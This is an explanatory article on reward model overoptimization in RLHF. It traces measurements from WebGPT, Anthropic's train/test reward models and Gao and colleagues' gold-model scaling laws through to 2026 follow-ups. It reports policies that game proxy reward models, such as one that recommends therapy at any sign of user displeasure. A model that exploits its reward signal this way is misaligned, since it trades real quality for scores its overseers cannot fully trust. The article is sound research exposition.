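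WebGPT's labelers took about ten minutes per comparison because they checked the claims in both answers against the cited sources. At that pace, the roughly 2,500 comparisons needed for one point on a curve take about 417 hours. The 21,548 comparisons that Nakano and colleagues collected over the project would have been enough for eight points. Researchers would need a separate curve for each reward model size to learn how size affects the curve. Eight curves of ten points each would take about 33,000 hours, or nearly 17 years of full-time work for one person.

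Even this precision is low for effects this small. Nakano and colleagues estimated that doubling a policy's parameter count raised its reward model score by about 0.09, which corresponds to a preference rate of 52%. The difference between two separately measured rates has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a gap of about 2 points could easily be due to chance.

Disagreement among labelers makes small effects even harder to detect. Two WebGPT labelers agreed on 73% of comparisons. If they judge independently and are equally accurate, each picks the better answer about 84% of the time. A policy that gives the better answer to 60% of questions would then win only 57% of comparisons. Its margin over 50% shrinks by a third, and detecting it takes more than twice as many comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers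 from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons.

### The ten-nat estimate

The estimate that quality starts to fall at about 10 nats under reinforcement learning comes from *Measuring Goodhart's law*, Hilton and Gao's April 2022 post for OpenAI. The post illustrates its methods with WebGPT's best-of-n results and has no reinforcement learning curve, so readers cannot check the estimate or see how much it varied between tasks. Hilton and Gao hoped to reach much larger divergences than this with better reward models and better reinforcement learning.

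By this estimate, the final summarization policies, at 14 and 18 nats, were past their peak quality, although people still preferred their summaries to human-written ones. How much they had lost depends on how steeply quality falls after the peak, which Gao and two colleagues measured later that year.

### Testing one reward model with another

The same month, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported a way to look for overoptimization that required fewer resources, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained chat assistants on crowdworkers' choices between pairs of responses. They split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a separate set of reward models on each half. Then they optimized policies against the first set (the "train" models) and used the second set (the "test" models) only to score the results.

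WebGPT's validation reward model worked on the same principle, but Nakano and colleagues had called it reliable only when reinforcement learning was not used. Bai and colleagues applied the idea to PPO, with seven model sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained all seven policies against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model in one group of runs, and each policy against a reward model of its own size in the other. Test reward models of all seven sizes then scored every policy.

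The train and test scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the train model gave higher scores than the test model. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly with the 52-billion-parameter test model. The data may partly explain this, because nearly all the comparisons were between responses from 52-billion-parameter models, and small policies write differently.

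A gap between the two scores shows that the train model has become overconfident, but both scores can still be rising. The test model may also make the same errors as the train model, as Bai and colleagues acknowledged when they called these experiments inconclusive. As a more direct check, they had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a policy saved during training. The policy improved significantly, but the improvement did not match the reward model's predictions.

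They also described an earlier failure in which policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They attributed this to training that over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two responses for the harmlessness data, so the data contained little guidance on how to write an excellent reply to a difficult request. A policy can therefore be past the peak for one part of its objective while still short of it for another.

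### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues also found that, during much of training, the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a pattern that later made a formula possible.

The gain in reward initially grows as the square root of the KL divergence, as a coin flip illustrates. Suppose a policy outputs heads half the time, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 0. If training raises the probability of heads by a small amount ε, the average reward rises by ε and the KL divergence rises by about 2ε². Doubling ε therefore doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the divergence. The same argument applies to any small change in a policy that had not already been optimized for the reward.

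This relation describes the proxy score. To find out what happens to the true objective, researchers still needed a cheap way to measure it.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

In October 2022, Gao and colleagues wrote that overoptimization had been "frequently observed, but not carefully measured" because human preference data was expensive. Instead of human judgments, they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train models to follow instructions, as the true objective. They called this model the gold reward model.

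The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, which would have taken people about 16,700 hours at WebGPT's pace. Gao and colleagues used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and measured the results with the gold model, which let them score every output of every policy.

Two tools came from the earlier projects. The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is from the summarization paper, and the estimator that reuses one set of samples for many values of n is from WebGPT. Following Bai and colleagues, they plotted results against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the gold score R followed

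R = d(α − βd)

where R is zero for the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The α term is the initial gain and the β term is the loss that eventually overtakes it. To find the peak, set the derivative α − 2βd to zero, which gives d = α/(2β). The KL divergence there is α²/(4β²), and the gold score is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

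With made-up values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| n | KL in nats | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 0.79 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Someone who stopped at 64 samples would see only improvement, and even at 1,000 samples the decline is small enough that noise in human labels could hide it.

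Gao and colleagues chose their formula by trying several on data up to n = 1,000, so a good fit in that range was only weak evidence for it. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, extending the range from about 6 nats to about 10, and the formula predicted the new results well. None of the earlier experiments had tested a prediction of this kind.

For PPO, the best fit was a different formula:

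R = d(α − β log d)

This formula cannot be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite. Alternatives without that flaw either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

### What the curves explained

The PPO formula may explain how the ten-nat estimate can fit with the results for the summarization policies. The gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. At x times that value of d, the score is x(1 − log x) times its peak value, whatever α and β are. If the peak is at 10 nats, a policy at 14 nats keeps 98% of the maximum gain and a policy at 18 nats keeps 95%, losses that labelers would hardly notice. The policy that wrote the failed summaries was at 250 nats, where x is 5 and the score is about three times as far below the starting level as the peak was above it. This is only an illustration, because Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to a different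 task and to a gold model's scores, but it matches what people saw in 2020.

The experiments also tested how the turning point depends on the proxy reward model, which the summarization work had left open. Both constants in the best-of-n formula changed smoothly as the proxy grew, and β fell, so larger proxies could be optimized against further and led to higher peaks. More training data also helped, although the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

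A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

As in the summarization work, best-of-n and PPO gave similar results at the same proxy score. Their curves looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of against KL divergence. However, PPO at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and it later peaked at a higher gold score.

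### Doubts about the KL penalty

Since at least 2019, OpenAI's researchers had used a KL penalty partly to keep policies from exploiting the reward model. Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths and found that, at a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping the run early would. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

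Earlier projects had begun to rely less on the KL penalty. Nakano and colleagues found that stopping training at a chosen KL divergence could partly replace tuning the penalty. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, which subtracts only 0.1 from the reward at a KL divergence of 100 nats, and said the penalty might be unnecessary.

The penalty may still be useful in other settings. Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be especially sensitive to their training settings. Stopping early also requires knowing when to stop, while a penalty can limit a run that nobody is checking.

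Their formula gives more support to another remedy, which is to collect fresh comparisons as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred the policy whose training data included comparisons from the updated models. Suppose a total distance d is divided into k equal stages, each with a new reward model and the same α and β. Adding up k stages of length d/k gives

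R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so the refreshes add βd log k to the final score. Gao and colleagues derived this but did not test it, and it cannot hold for very large k because the PPO formula fails at short distances.

### A gold reward model is not a person

One objection is that the gold model is itself an imperfect imitation of human judgment. In an example from the paper's appendix, the question is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers is "A sponge", which gets a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 describes a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets water in and damages vehicles. It gets a higher gold score, 0.55, although most people would not consider it a better answer.

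The proxies and the gold model are also all GPT-3 models with an added output for the score. If they overrate the same answers, the gold score will not reflect some of the damage, and people might see quality fall sooner than it does in the curves. Gao and colleagues listed this correlation among reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. Their labels were also free of noise, because the response with the higher gold score always won, whereas human labelers often disagree.

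The experiment is still informative about the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels. It leaves out the gap between those labels and what people really want, which can only add to the problem.

### Later revisions

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

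√min(log M, K)

In a simplified model, each response has a true quality drawn from a normal distribution. The best of m draws is typically about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average, and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the data limit the gain to roughly √(2 log M), however hard one optimizes. A separate argument limits the gain from K nats of optimization to √(2K), however much data one has. The two limits meet when K is about log M, so the useful amount of optimization grows with log M, and doubling the data adds only about 0.7 nats.

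To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. √log M fit clearly better than log M only for the larger proxies trained on noise-free labels. With either formula, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

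The theory does not explain why quality falls. Its ideal proxy scores each response at its expected quality given the data, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers expected quality, though the gain levels off. A decline requires a proxy with worse errors, which trained networks evidently have. Aouad and colleagues also left tests with human preferences to future work.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, did use human ratings. They showed mathematically that for small amounts of optimization, the gain in true quality is approximately

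A√KL + B·KL

This is the best-of-n formula from 2022, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. Gao and colleagues had found it by trial and error, but Choi and colleagues derived it for an idealized optimizer that gradually shifts weight toward high-scoring outputs. In their derivation, A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and true quality, times the standard deviation of true quality. Researchers can therefore estimate the start of the curve from rated examples before optimizing anything.

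They tested this on existing collections of machine-written summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. In most of the tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the other raters' average as the true objective. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items, then predicted how the average quality of the rest would change as they gave more weight to items with high proxy scores. For summaries, the actual gain at 0.10 nats averaged 0.215 rating points, and the predictions missed by 0.017 with the B term and 0.031 without it.

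However, the range is very short. The main tests ended at 0.10 nats, while best-of-2 sampling already reaches 0.19. Choi and colleagues caution that a negative B means the gains are starting to level off, but does not predict that quality will eventually fall.
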